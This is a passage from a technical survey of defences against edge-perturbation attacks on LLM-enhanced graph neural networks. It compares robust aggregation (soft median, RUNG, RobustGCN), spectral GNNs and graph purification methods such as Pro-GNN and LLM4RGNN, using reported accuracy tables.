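If the attacker only adds edges, a median over *d* real neighbours therefore withstands *d* − 1 false ones. This gives a node with two real neighbours little protection. If their values are 0.9 and 1.1, one false neighbour at 6.0 leaves the median at 1.1, but a second moves it to 3.55 and a third to 6.0. Including the node's own value in the median lets it withstand only one more false edge. An attacker who can also remove edges needs even fewer additions. Replacing the neighbour at 1.1 with a false one at 6.0 already moves the median to 3.45.

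Such nodes are common in citation graphs. The average paper in Cora has four neighbours, and a 20% perturbation rate lets an attacker change about 1,086 edges. Lei and colleagues test on a fifth of the nodes in their evasion experiments, or about 542 papers, so the attacker could give every test paper two false neighbours. That would overwhelm a median at papers with one or two real neighbours, but not at the average paper.

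The breakdown point is a worst-case measure, and *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) notes that it assumes unbounded attacks, whereas the effect of adding edges is bounded. An attacker who only adds edges has to choose among existing nodes. If the text encoder scales every vector to length 1, as many sentence encoders do, one false neighbour can shift a mean of *d* real neighbours by at most 2/(*d* + 1), so the mean is less fragile than its breakdown point suggests. A median can also fail before it reaches its breakdown point, because even a small shift can change the prediction for a node near the boundary between two classes.

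### The soft median

An ordinary median is awkward to use inside a GNN. Text vectors have hundreds of entries, and a separate median for each entry depends on only one or two neighbours, so training gets little information from the rest. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* found that a differentiable version took too much computation to repeat at every message-passing step. It built its method on the medoid instead, which is the neighbour with the smallest total distance to all the others:

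$$t_{\text{Medoid}} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y \rVert$$

Finding the medoid requires the distance between every pair of neighbours, which means 2,016 distances for a node with 64 neighbours. The soft median needs only one distance per neighbour. It first takes the median of each entry to get a reference vector $\bar{x}$, then measures how far each neighbour is from it and computes a weighted mean:

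$$w_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j - \bar{x} \rVert / (T\sqrt{p})\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\lVert x_k - \bar{x} \rVert / (T\sqrt{p})\right)}, \qquad \text{SoftMedian} = \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here *p* is the number of entries in each vector and *T* is a temperature. A low temperature concentrates the weight on neighbours close to the median, and a very high one gives the ordinary mean. In the example with seven neighbours, *T* = 1 gives 1.06, and each false neighbour has 0.16% of the weight. At *T* = 10 the result is 2.02, so most of the protection is lost.

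Geisler and colleagues report that the soft median is about as robust as the earlier medoid-based method and needs much less memory. Lei and colleagues tested the soft median with graph diffusion, which replaces a node's direct neighbours with a larger set of nearby nodes, up to 64 in their configuration. Diffusion partly addresses the problem of nodes with two neighbours, because the median now includes the neighbours of those neighbours. But it also adds nodes near each false neighbour, so it does not guarantee that most of the nodes in the median are genuine.

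### ElasticGNN and RUNG

ElasticGNN, from 2021, and RUNG, from 2024, treat aggregation as an optimisation problem. A small neural network first turns each node's text features into a starting vector $f_i^{0}$. The model then looks for final vectors $f_i$ that stay close to the starting vectors but also differ little across edges. It measures the difference across an edge as

$$y_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\rVert$$

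where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node *i*. The effect of a false edge depends on how the penalty for this difference grows. The slope of the penalty is the strength with which the edge pulls its two ends together.

| Penalty | Pull at *y* = 0.1 | Pull at *y* = 0.5 | Pull at *y* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference, *y*²/2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Absolute difference, *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
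| RUNG's penalty with γ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging corresponds to the squared penalty, under which the most dissimilar neighbour pulls hardest. ElasticGNN combines the squared and absolute penalties:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert f_i - f_i^{0} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_{(i,j)} y_{ij}^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{(i,j)} y_{ij}$$

Each round of ElasticGNN begins with ordinary message passing, which mixes each node's starting vector (weight 1/(1 + λ₂)) with its neighbourhood average (weight λ₂/(1 + λ₂)). ElasticGNN then computes a correction for every edge from the difference between the vectors at its two ends. It shortens any correction longer than λ₁ to that length and applies the corrections to the nodes.

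The limit applies only to the absolute part. Lei and colleagues chose a λ₂ of either 3 or 6, which gave the neighbourhood average a weight of at least three quarters. Nothing limited a false neighbour's influence on that average. This may be why ElasticGNN did poorly in their tests.

RUNG uses a penalty that stops growing at a distance γ:

$$\rho_\gamma(y) = \begin{cases} y - \dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma} & \text{if } y < \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{\gamma}{2} & \text{if } y \geq \gamma \end{cases}$$

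To minimise it, RUNG repeatedly computes a weight for each edge and then a weighted average:

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2y_{ij}} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}\right), \qquad f_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, f_j + \lambda f_i^{0}}{\sum_{j \in N_i} \frac{w_{ij}}{d_i} + \lambda}$$

With γ = 1, an edge has weight 4.5 at distance 0.1, 0.5 at distance 0.5 and zero at any distance of 1 or more. The constant λ sets how strongly the node's own starting vector counts. If all of a node's edges have weight zero, RUNG uses that vector alone.

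An absolute penalty leaves each distant neighbour with a small, constant influence, and several false neighbours from the same class add up to a noticeable bias. RUNG removes that bias by ignoring distant neighbours. In effect it prunes edges, as GNNGuard does, but it compares vectors from a network trained to separate the classes, whereas GNNGuard's first layer compares the text encoder's vectors.

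### RobustGCN

RobustGCN, from 2019, represents each node by a mean vector $\mu_j$ and a variance vector $v_j$, which expresses how uncertain the model is about each entry. It gives uncertain neighbours less weight. With $a_j = \exp(-v_j)$, one layer computes

$$\mu_i' = \phi\left(\sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} \frac{\mu_j \odot a_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, W_\mu\right), \qquad v_i' = \phi\left(\sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} \frac{v_j \odot a_j \odot a_j}{d_i d_j}\, W_v\right)$$

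where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, $W_\mu$ and $W_v$ are trained matrices, φ is a simple non-linear function and the counts $d_i$ include the node itself. An entry with variance 0 has weight 1, and one with variance 3 has weight 0.05. After the last layer, RobustGCN draws a vector from the resulting distribution and classifies the node from it.

The weighting is meant to reduce the damage that attacked nodes pass on, since their neighbours disagree with one another and should give them high variance. But the weight $a_j$ depends only on the neighbour *j*, not on how well it fits node *i*. In the first aggregation, the variance comes from the neighbour's own text, so a typical database paper with a clear abstract may receive full weight when a false edge links it to a machine-learning paper.

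The soft median and RUNG compare vectors, and they work only if most of a node's neighbours are genuine and have similar features. RobustGCN uses learned uncertainty instead, but it also needs enough reliable neighbours to outweigh the false ones. None of these methods can restore a real edge that an attacker has removed.

### Evasion attacks on LLM-enhanced GNNs

Lei and colleagues ran all four methods with RoBERTa features under the 20% structural evasion attack from the previous section. The table shows their percentage accuracy on clean and attacked data.

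| Model | Cora | PubMed | WikiCS | Instagram | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 87.8 / 73.3 | 88.8 / 82.9 | 84.9 / 31.5 | 66.8 / 60.6 | 67.8 / 65.2 |
| RobustGCN | 87.7 / 73.5 | 87.9 / 82.2 | 84.4 / 36.9 | 68.0 / 64.7 | 63.1 / 57.6 |
| ElasticGNN | 88.3 / 74.9 | 89.9 / 84.2 | 85.5 / 57.8 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 64.1 / 54.1 |
| Soft median with diffusion | 85.4 / 80.0 | 90.8 / 87.4 | 83.5 / 81.4 | 65.5 / 62.9 | 62.9 / 63.1 |
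| RUNG | 84.9 / 84.6 | 90.7 / 90.7 | 84.4 / 82.7 | 66.4 / 67.1 | 58.8 / 58.1 |

RUNG lost less than two points under attack on every graph in the table. On WikiCS, it scored 51 points more than the plain GCN under attack and only half a point less on clean data, so it raises average accuracy if more than about 1% of inputs are attacked. On Cora, where RUNG scored 2.8 points less than the plain GCN on clean data, that threshold is 20%. The soft median also protected WikiCS well but lost over five points under attack on Cora, perhaps because it gives distant neighbours a small weight rather than none. RobustGCN was barely better than no defence on most of these graphs.

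On Reddit, all of these methods scored lower under attack than the undefended GCN. Pruning also failed on this dataset, because text similarity is a poor predictor of class there.

RUNG was about as accurate as GNNGuard under attack, averaging 76.1% against 75.6% over the six graphs on which both have results. But RUNG depended much less on the text encoder. On Cora, it scored 78.0% with word counts and 82.4% with Mistral-7B features, while GNNGuard scored 67.2% and 73.4%. On PubMed with Mistral-7B features, RUNG scored 92.3% and GNNGuard 84.6%. This is probably because RUNG's starting network learns from the class labels which parts of the text vector matter, so it can work with an encoder whose raw similarities are uninformative. RUNG is therefore the safer choice for a defender who cannot replace a general-purpose LLM encoder with a sentence encoder, provided the attacker does not alter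 the texts.

RUNG results would be most useful on the shopping graphs Photo and Computer, where GNNGuard was weakest, but Lei and colleagues have none for these graphs or for History and ogbn-arxiv. They attribute missing results to memory and scaling limits. The soft median also has no results on Photo, Computer or ogbn-arxiv, although Geisler and colleagues designed it for large graphs. They studied attacks on all nodes at once in graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes, and attacks on single nodes in graphs of up to 111 million.

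### Why RobustGCN fails with Mistral-7B features

RobustGCN can fail even without an attack. On clean WikiCS data, it scored 82.9% with word counts and 84.4% with RoBERTa features, but 27.0% with Mistral-7B features. The Mistral-7B features were usable, since a plain GCN scored 83.4% with them and EvenNet, described below, scored 87.1%.

Lei and colleagues give no cause, but RobustGCN with Mistral-7B features probably assigned nearly every node to one class on Photo, Computer and ogbn-arxiv. Its accuracy on these datasets was the same to two decimal places with and without the attack, at 42.14%, 25.89% and 5.86% respectively. So many false edges would almost certainly have changed the accuracy of a model that used information from neighbouring nodes at all.

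The way the weights are calculated could explain this. If the features are large, the first layer can produce large variances, which make the weight $\exp(-v_j)$ almost zero. At a variance of 10, it is 0.00005. RobustGCN applies this weight to the node's own vector as well as to its neighbours' vectors, so hardly any information about the text would reach the next layer. General-purpose LLMs can produce vectors with some very large entries, whereas many sentence encoders scale their output to length 1.

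This explanation is an inference, but it fits the smaller drop in accuracy of the graph attention network (GAT), which also puts trained scores through an exponential. On WikiCS, GAT fell from 82.4% with word counts to 66.3% with Mistral-7B. A simple test would be to scale the Mistral-7B vectors to length 1 and retrain RobustGCN. If its accuracy recovered, the problem would be how the features were prepared, not the combination of this defence with an LLM.

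### Spectral GNNs and poisoning

The most accurate models under structural poisoning were not designed around a median. APPNP, GPRGNN and EvenNet are spectral GNNs, so called because their designs treat aggregation as filtering a signal on the graph. Each first computes a vector or prediction $H^{0}$ from every node's own text and then spreads it over the graph. With $\hat{A}$ as the adjacency matrix scaled for the number of neighbours, APPNP repeats

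$$H^{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}H^{k} + \alpha H^{0}$$

Every step thus restores a share α of the node's own prediction. GPRGNN learns a separate weight for each distance, and EvenNet keeps only the even distances:

$$Z_{\text{GPRGNN}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \hat{A}^k H^{0}, \qquad Z_{\text{EvenNet}} = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2 \rfloor} \gamma_{2k} \hat{A}^{2k} H^{0}$$

EvenNet therefore uses a node's own text and its neighbours' neighbours but not its direct neighbours.

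In the poisoning test, HeuristicAttack changed 30% of the edges before training. With RoBERTa features, the clean and poisoned accuracies (%) were:

| Model | Cora | PubMed | Instagram | Reddit | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 84.0 / 69.6 | 87.4 / 78.4 | 66.7 / 63.9 | 63.4 / 52.8 | 83.6 / 68.5 |
| RUNG | 83.4 / 79.2 | 88.9 / 87.6 | 66.8 / 63.9 | 62.9 / 54.6 | – |
| APPNP | 85.0 / 80.6 | 89.1 / 88.2 | 67.5 / 66.2 | 63.8 / 59.6 | 84.4 / 83.7 |
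| GPRGNN | 85.1 / 79.9 | 89.1 / 87.4 | 67.3 / 73.2 | 63.7 / 68.6 | 84.1 / 82.7 |
| EvenNet | 84.1 / 80.8 | 89.0 / 88.9 | 67.1 / 81.1 | 63.2 / 68.7 | 83.9 / 84.1 |
| SFT-neighbor | 79.4 / 69.7 | 93.8 / 92.3 | 66.9 / 62.5 | 66.0 / 51.9 | 85.7 / 82.8 |

EvenNet had the best average rank of all the GNNs. Lei and colleagues credit the spectral models' flexible use of more distant neighbours. The choice of α or of the distance weights probably also matters. In a poisoning test, the validation nodes are part of the poisoned graph, so tuning can shift weight from the unreliable edges to the node's own text. In an evasion test, tuning takes place on a clean graph, so it can't adjust for the attack. The spectral models were indeed less impressive under evasion. On WikiCS, APPNP scored 76.5%, GPRGNN 74.4% and EvenNet 63.0%, all well below RUNG.

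EvenNet's rise from 67.1% to 81.1% on Instagram is not ordinary robustness, because the attack made the task easier. HeuristicAttack connects nodes of different classes, and Instagram has only two. A path over two such edges leads from one class to the other and back again. With two equally common classes and a share *h* of edges within classes, the chance that a random two-step path ends in the starting class is roughly

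$$h^2 + (1-h)^2$$

If the attack pushes *h* down to 0.2 in a graph with two classes, a neighbour's neighbour has a 68% chance of sharing the node's class, so it is a useful guide to class even though direct neighbours are misleading. With seven classes, as in Cora, the same *h* gives about 15%, which is close to chance.

The other results are consistent with this explanation. GPRGNN, which can learn a negative weight for direct neighbours, also gained on Instagram and Reddit, the other graph with two classes, but APPNP, whose weights are always positive, did not. An attacker who knew about EvenNet would avoid creating such a pattern, so these two gains should not count as evidence of protection.

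Even without them, EvenNet scored 11 points higher than the neighbour-text model, SFT-neighbor, on Cora under poisoning. It also scored higher on CiteSeer, WikiCS and History, and lower only on PubMed. On Cora, EvenNet also beat a fine-tuned Mistral-7B without neighbours, with 80.8% against 75.5%, so here using the graph with a defence worked better than not using it. Only 10% of the nodes were available for training, compared with 60% in the evasion tests. With so few labelled examples to fine-tune on, the LLM has more to gain from neighbours.

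A better encoder gives some protection even with ordinary aggregation. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight language-model encoders with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE) and found that these combinations held up better under poisoning than a baseline with shallow text features. None of the three GNNs uses robust aggregation, so the study does not test whether it would add to this benefit. The poisoning results on Cora suggest that it does, where RUNG's lead over a plain GCN was 4.0 points with word counts and 9.7 with RoBERTa.

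### Aggregation steps in projector models

Lei and colleagues tried noisy training, similarity filters and attack detection on GraphLLMs, but not a robust average. The suggestions below for adding one to a GraphLLM are therefore inferences from the models' designs.

GraphPrompter is the easiest model to adapt, because RUNG or a GNN with the soft median could replace the GNN in front of its projector. Both are differentiable, so the new GNN and the projector could still learn together from the LLM's answers. The extra computation would probably be small beside that of a 7-billion-parameter LLM. It remains unclear whether RUNG would learn the class-separating vectors it needs when the training signal has to pass through a frozen LLM.

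A soft median could directly replace the mean in LLaGA's hop-averaging template. The defender would recompute the hop vectors and retrain only the projector. Two details would limit the protection. LLaGA's first-hop average leaves out the target's own vector, so two false neighbours are enough to break the median at a paper with two real ones. The averages also use raw text vectors, so RUNG's distance cutoff would depend on the text encoder, much as GNNGuard's does, unless the defender first trained a network to separate the classes.

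Indirect evidence suggests that changing this average would help. Under the evasion attack, LLaGA's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.2% on Cora and from 84.9% to 67.0% on WikiCS. When Lei and colleagues added a similarity filter like GNNGuard's, accuracy under attack was 81.9% on Cora and 82.9% on WikiCS. The filter lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points on both graphs and by almost 12 on Reddit. A soft median depends on the same kind of agreement between neighbours, so it would probably reduce clean accuracy on Reddit too.

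Robust aggregation cannot be applied directly to LLaGA because its neighbour tree does not average neighbours. A defender could instead favour neighbours close to the neighbourhood's median when filling the tree, but any false neighbours selected would still reach the LLM as separate vectors. GraphGPT's encoder has an aggregation rule, but replacing it would probably require new pre-training.

### Attention in neighbour-text models

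SFT-neighbor combines its neighbours only in the LLM's attention layers. An attention layer computes a weighted mean,

$$o = \sum_j a_j u_j, \qquad a_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

where $u_j$ is a vector for one piece of the prompt and the LLM computes the weight $a_j$ from the content. Training may teach the model to give an irrelevant text little weight, but nothing in the formula prevents a single false neighbour from getting almost all of it. In the worst case, attention therefore offers no more protection than a mean.

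Even without any added defence, SFT-neighbor beats the best robust aggregation method on some graphs. Under the evasion attack on WikiCS, it scored 86.0% and RUNG scored 82.7%. It also scored higher on PubMed, Instagram and Reddit. RUNG scored higher on CiteSeer and on Cora, where it reached 84.6% against 82.4%.

The lead on WikiCS comes from the LLM reading the target's text. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 87.3% there without neighbours, and real neighbours raised this by less than half a point. False neighbours left it less accurate than having none. On Cora, where neighbours add 5.3 points, SFT-neighbor lost 5.9 points under attack, while RUNG lost 0.4. Three other LLMs of about 8 billion parameters lost 6.7 to 7.6 points in the same test, so the weakness is not limited to Mistral-7B.

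Lei and colleagues also tried to influence the weighting by putting the assumption behind robust aggregation into the prompt. They told the model to use neighbours only if these were similar to the target or to one another. With this instruction, accuracy under attack changed from 82.4% to 81.1% on Cora and from 86.0% to 86.4% on WikiCS. Both changes were within the variation between runs.

Choosing which neighbours enter the prompt had a clearer effect. On Cora under attack, picking neighbours at random instead of by their number of edges lowered accuracy to 79.1%, while a similarity filter raised it to 84.2%. A defender could also rank neighbours by their distance from the neighbourhood's median, but this would again fail once most neighbours were false.

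Another possibility is to aggregate outside the LLM. The model could classify the target once with each neighbour's text, and a median could combine the scores for each class. With six neighbours, two false ones could not move that median arbitrarily far. This method would take up to six LLM runs per node instead of one. The model would also never process two neighbours together, so it might lose some of the accuracy that neighbours add on clean data.

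## Graph purification: repairing the graph before the model uses it

Graph purification estimates a cleaner version of the whole graph and gives it to the model. A pruning rule such as GCN-Jaccard keeps or removes each edge based only on the texts at its two ends. A purifier also uses patterns across the graph, or searches for missing edges, so it can restore edges that an attacker has removed. In principle, any GNN or GraphLLM can take the purified graph as input.

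### GCN-SVD

GCN-SVD, from 2020, uses only the adjacency matrix *A*. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size, and GCN-SVD keeps the *r* largest:

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \hat{A} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The large components describe broad patterns, such as groups of papers that cite one another. A single false edge between two groups mostly affects the small components, which GCN-SVD discards.

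Suppose a graph has eight papers in two fields of four, and every paper links to itself and to the other three in its field. Two components reproduce this graph exactly. If an attacker adds one edge between the fields, a reconstruction from the two largest components gives that edge a weight of 0.45 instead of 1, and keeps the links between different papers in the same field within 0.02 of 1. But it also adds edges that don't exist in the graph, linking the paper at each end of the false edge to the three remaining papers in the other field with a weight of 0.18 each.

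GCN-SVD assumes that false edges are scattered. If an attacker links many papers in one field to many in another, the false edges form a broad pattern, which GCN-SVD preserves in the largest components. GCN-SVD also ignores the texts, so neither a better text encoder nor an attack on the texts affects its repairs.

Finding a few components of a sparse matrix takes fairly little computation, but the repaired matrix has a weight for almost every pair of nodes. For PubMed, 389 million entries replace 44,338 edges.

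### Pro-GNN

Pro-GNN, also from 2020, learns a new adjacency matrix *S* and the GNN's parameters θ together. It minimises

$$\lVert A-S\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert S\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert S\rVert_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, y)$$

where *S* is symmetric and its entries lie between 0 and 1. The first term keeps *S* close to the observed graph. The sparsity term, weighted by α, adds up all the edge weights, so it favours graphs with few edges. The low-rank term, weighted by β, adds up the singular values and so favours a few broad patterns, as GCN-SVD does. The last term is the GNN's ordinary training loss on the known classes *y*.

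The feature-smoothness term, weighted by λ, penalises edges between nodes with different features. The matrix $\hat{L}$ is the normalised Laplacian of *S*, and the term equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\, y_{ij}^2$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the distance between the two nodes' feature vectors, scaled by their neighbour counts as in ElasticGNN. Without the low-rank term and the GNN's loss, and with the neighbour counts held fixed, the best weight for an existing edge would be

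$$S_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2} - \frac{\lambda y_{ij}^2}{4}\right)$$

With λ = 1 and α close to zero, an edge keeps 75% of its weight at a distance of 1 and loses all of it at a distance of 2. This part of Pro-GNN therefore prunes edges gradually and never adds any. Only the low-rank term or the GNN's loss can add edges.

Like other pruning methods, Pro-GNN depends on the text encoder, and it is also sensitive to the scale of the feature vectors. Multiplying every vector by ten makes the smoothness term a hundred times larger, so a λ tuned to sentence encoders with vectors of length 1 could make Pro-GNN delete nearly every edge when the features are longer vectors from a general-purpose LLM.

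The main obstacle is computing time. Each update of *S* includes a singular value decomposition, and the time for a full decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes. PubMed has about seven times as many nodes as Cora, so each decomposition takes almost 400 times as long. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pro-GNN produced no result within 15 days on PubMed, or on samples of 12,000 to 14,000 nodes from ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv.

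Lei and colleagues tested Pro-GNN with RoBERTa features under structural poisoning. They call its results promising, though the spectral GNNs performed best, and they consider Pro-GNN's heavy computation a significant practical limitation. APPNP and EvenNet don't need Pro-GNN's decomposition step, so Pro-GNN would have to be clearly more accurate to justify the extra time.

### Stable

Stable, from 2022, repairs the graph without using class labels. It first deletes edges between nodes with low Jaccard similarity. It then trains an encoder on this pruned graph and on copies with a few of the deleted edges put back, so that the node vectors depend little on suspicious edges. Finally, it deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar vectors, links each node to its *k* most similar nodes and trains a GCN on the repaired graph.

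Stable relies on the first filter to remove enough false edges that the encoder learns from a mostly genuine graph. Like GCN-Jaccard, this filter needs word counts, or a cosine cutoff if the features are dense. Stable avoids Pro-GNN's repeated decompositions, and Zhang and colleagues could run it on all five of their datasets. Finding each node's most similar nodes still requires comparing all pairs, unless the defender uses an approximate search.

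### LLM4RGNN: an LLM that rates edges

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much protection language-model features give on their own. They used Mettack to change 20% of the edges in Cora and PubMed and trained six LLM-enhanced GNNs on the poisoned graphs. These included TAPE and GCNs with features from E5, Sentence-BERT and Llama-2-7B. The six models lost an average of 23.1% of their accuracy, compared with 35.5% for a GCN with word-count or TF-IDF features. That GCN's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 57.4% on Cora and from 85.6% to 52.1% on PubMed.

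Their defence, LLM4RGNN, published at the KDD conference in 2025, uses an LLM to rate how closely the texts at the two ends of an edge are related. Having GPT-4 rate every possible pair of nodes in PubMed would cost about $9.72 million, so they used GPT-4 only to create training data for a smaller model. The method has four steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues attacked a graph of recent arXiv papers with three known attacks. They asked GPT-4 to rate false and genuine edges from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (directly relevant) and to explain each rating. They discarded ratings that contradicted the truth, such as a 5 for a false edge, which left 26,518 examples at a cost of $247.
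2. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these ratings and explanations, which took less than nine hours. This step does not have to be repeated for each new graph.
3. For a new graph, Mistral-7B rates every existing edge, and LLM4RGNN deletes those at or below a cutoff. A cutoff of 4 worked best under attack, so only edges rated 5 or 6 survived.
4. A small neural network learns from Mistral-7B's ratings to predict missing edges from Sentence-BERT vectors. LLM4RGNN adds up to *K* of the most probable edges for each node, with *K* between 1 and 9.

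By the distinction above, the third step is a pruning rule that uses an LLM instead of a similarity score. Only the fourth step can restore missing edges.

Two other methods from 2024 use language models to repair graphs. GraphEdit has an LLM identify noisy edges and find hidden relations between unconnected nodes, but it aims to improve accuracy on ordinary graphs, not to protect against attacks. LangGSL alternates between training a small language model and training a graph-repairing model. The language model supplies node vectors and provisional labels, and the graph model returns updated labels for the language model's next round of training.

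Zhang and colleagues compared LLM4RGNN with GraphEdit and the older purifiers, using a GCN each time. They tested them against Mettack at a 20% perturbation rate and DICE at 40%. DICE removes edges within classes and adds edges between classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Purifier | Cora, clean | Cora, Mettack | Cora, DICE | PubMed, clean | PubMed, Mettack | PubMed, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
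| None | 84.3 | 57.4 | 71.6 | 85.6 | 52.1 | 74.5 |
| Pro-GNN | 80.9 | 76.1 | 71.8 | – | – | – |
| Stable | 85.1 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 84.1 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| GraphEdit | 76.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 83.0 |
| LLM4RGNN | 84.1 | 81.4 | 79.5 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 84.9 |

LLM4RGNN was the most accurate under both attacks on both graphs. The older purifiers were less consistent. Pro-GNN recovered most of the accuracy lost to Mettack on Cora, but under DICE it was no better than the undefended GCN. Stable was also no better than the undefended GCN under DICE on PubMed. GraphEdit lowered accuracy on the clean Cora graph by eight points, and under DICE it was less accurate than no defence.

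The comparison does not include a simple cosine cutoff on sentence vectors, so it cannot show whether ratings from a 7-billion-parameter model identify false edges better than that rule, which needs far less compute. Rating one edge took about 0.7 seconds. On the full ogbn-arxiv graph, which has almost 1.2 million edges, LLM4RGNN took seven hours with parallel processing and raised the GCN's accuracy under DICE at 40% from 56.8% to 68.4%.

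### How LLM4RGNN changes the graph

How well Mistral-7B detected false edges depended strongly on the graph. Under Mettack at 20%, LLM4RGNN removed 96% of the false edges in the ogbn-arxiv sample and 90% in Cora, but only 57% in PubMed. The model had learned from computer-science papers, and PubMed's texts are all about diabetes, so the unfamiliar subject, the similarity of the texts, or both could explain the difference.

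Yet the GCN lost only about a point on PubMed, probably because LLM4RGNN added so many edges. About 3,800 false edges remained, but LLM4RGNN added 97,057 edges to a graph that originally had 44,338. On Cora, it added 9,878 to the original 5,429. It added more edges than the graph originally had in all five datasets, so it changes the graph more than the word "repair" suggests.

Under Mettack, deleting edges alone brought the GCN to 78.7% on Cora and 71.1% on CiteSeer. Also adding edges raised these figures to 81.4% and 74.1%. Some of this improvement may have little to do with undoing the attack, because the new edges gave the GCN information about the texts that its own features lacked. Those features were shallow, mostly word counts, while the new edges were based on estimates from Sentence-BERT and Mistral-7B of which papers are related.

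This could also explain why the GCN was more accurate on the attacked ogbn-arxiv sample (69.2%) than on the clean one (68.2%), with LLM4RGNN applied to both. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the false edges helped train the edge predictor by providing negative examples. Testing the GCN with language-model features would help distinguish these explanations, since the new edges would then add less.

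Zhang and colleagues report how many false edges LLM4RGNN removed but not how many genuine ones. On clean Cora, deletion alone lowered the GCN's accuracy by only half a point. But they apparently chose a cutoff of 1 or 2 for clean graphs and between 2 and 4 for attacked ones. A defender who does not know whether the graph was attacked cannot make that choice, and a cutoff of 4 would delete more genuine edges.

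### Poisoning tests with language-model features

Ma and colleagues provide the missing combination of language-model features and a cleaned graph in their study of March 2026, although their purifier is simpler. They tested eight encoders:

- TAPE and KEA, which has GPT-3.5 extract key terms instead of writing explanations
- the larger embedding models LLaMA-2-7B, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Linq-Embed-Mistral
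- the smaller models SimTeG, E5-Large and ModernBERT, fine-tuned on each dataset.

Nettack, SGA and NAG-R attacked individual nodes by changing up to five edges per target, while Mettack, DICE and PGA were meant to lower accuracy on the whole test set. The datasets were Cora, PubMed and samples of ogbn-products and tape-arxiv23, a set of arXiv papers from 2023 or later. Most of the language models are too old to have been trained on these papers.

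Mettack did much less damage here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. At the same 20% rate on Cora and PubMed, a GCN with shallow features lost 11% of its accuracy on average, and GCNs with the eight encoders lost 9%. Lei and colleagues also found Mettack weak against models tuned on validation data, which may explain part of the difference. The 23.1% loss is therefore not a reliable estimate of how vulnerable LLM-enhanced GNNs are in general.

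Ma and colleagues purified the graph by pruning edges with a cosine-similarity cutoff, as Cosine-GCN does, so their method restores no edges. They applied it to GCNs with TAPE and E5-Large features. The table shows the results at a 20% rate for Mettack and 40% for DICE, with GraphSAGE's accuracy on the unpurified graph for comparison.

| Dataset and encoder | GCN, clean | GCN, Mettack | GCN, Mettack, purified | GCN, DICE | GCN, DICE, purified | GraphSAGE, Mettack, unpurified |
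|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, TAPE | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 78.2 |
| Cora, E5-Large | 84.4 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 81.6 |
| PubMed, TAPE | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 85.7 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| PubMed, E5-Large | 93.1 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 85.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| ogbn-products, TAPE | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| ogbn-products, E5-Large | 85.0 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
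| tape-arxiv23, TAPE | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| tape-arxiv23, E5-Large | 73.1 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 72.1 | 71.9 |

The clean accuracy for E5-Large on PubMed is calculated from the attacked accuracy and relative loss in Ma and colleagues' main results. Their purification results list it as 87.2%, which does not match those figures.

Purification worked very well on PubMed, where Mistral-7B had missed over 40% of the false edges. Purification probably did well there because TAPE and E5-Large were fine-tuned to predict the classes, so nodes of the same class have similar vectors even though all the texts are about diabetes. The cutoff then removes edges between nodes whose texts suggest different classes.

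The largest gains came on PubMed and tape-arxiv23. He et al. had found that edges added almost nothing to language-model features on these two datasets, so much of the recovered accuracy may come from the texts alone. On Cora, where edges are more useful, purification raised accuracy by at most about one point under either attack, and with TAPE it didn't raise accuracy at all under Mettack. A comparison with a text-only classifier that uses the same fine-tuned encoder would show how much the purified edges contribute.

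Replacing the GCN with GraphSAGE protected against Mettack about as well as purification did. In all eight cases, GraphSAGE on the unpurified graph scored within about 1.2 points of the GCN on the purified one. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from the neighbourhood average, so false neighbours do not dilute it. For an LLM-enhanced GNN with good features, switching to GraphSAGE is worth trying before a more computationally demanding purifier.

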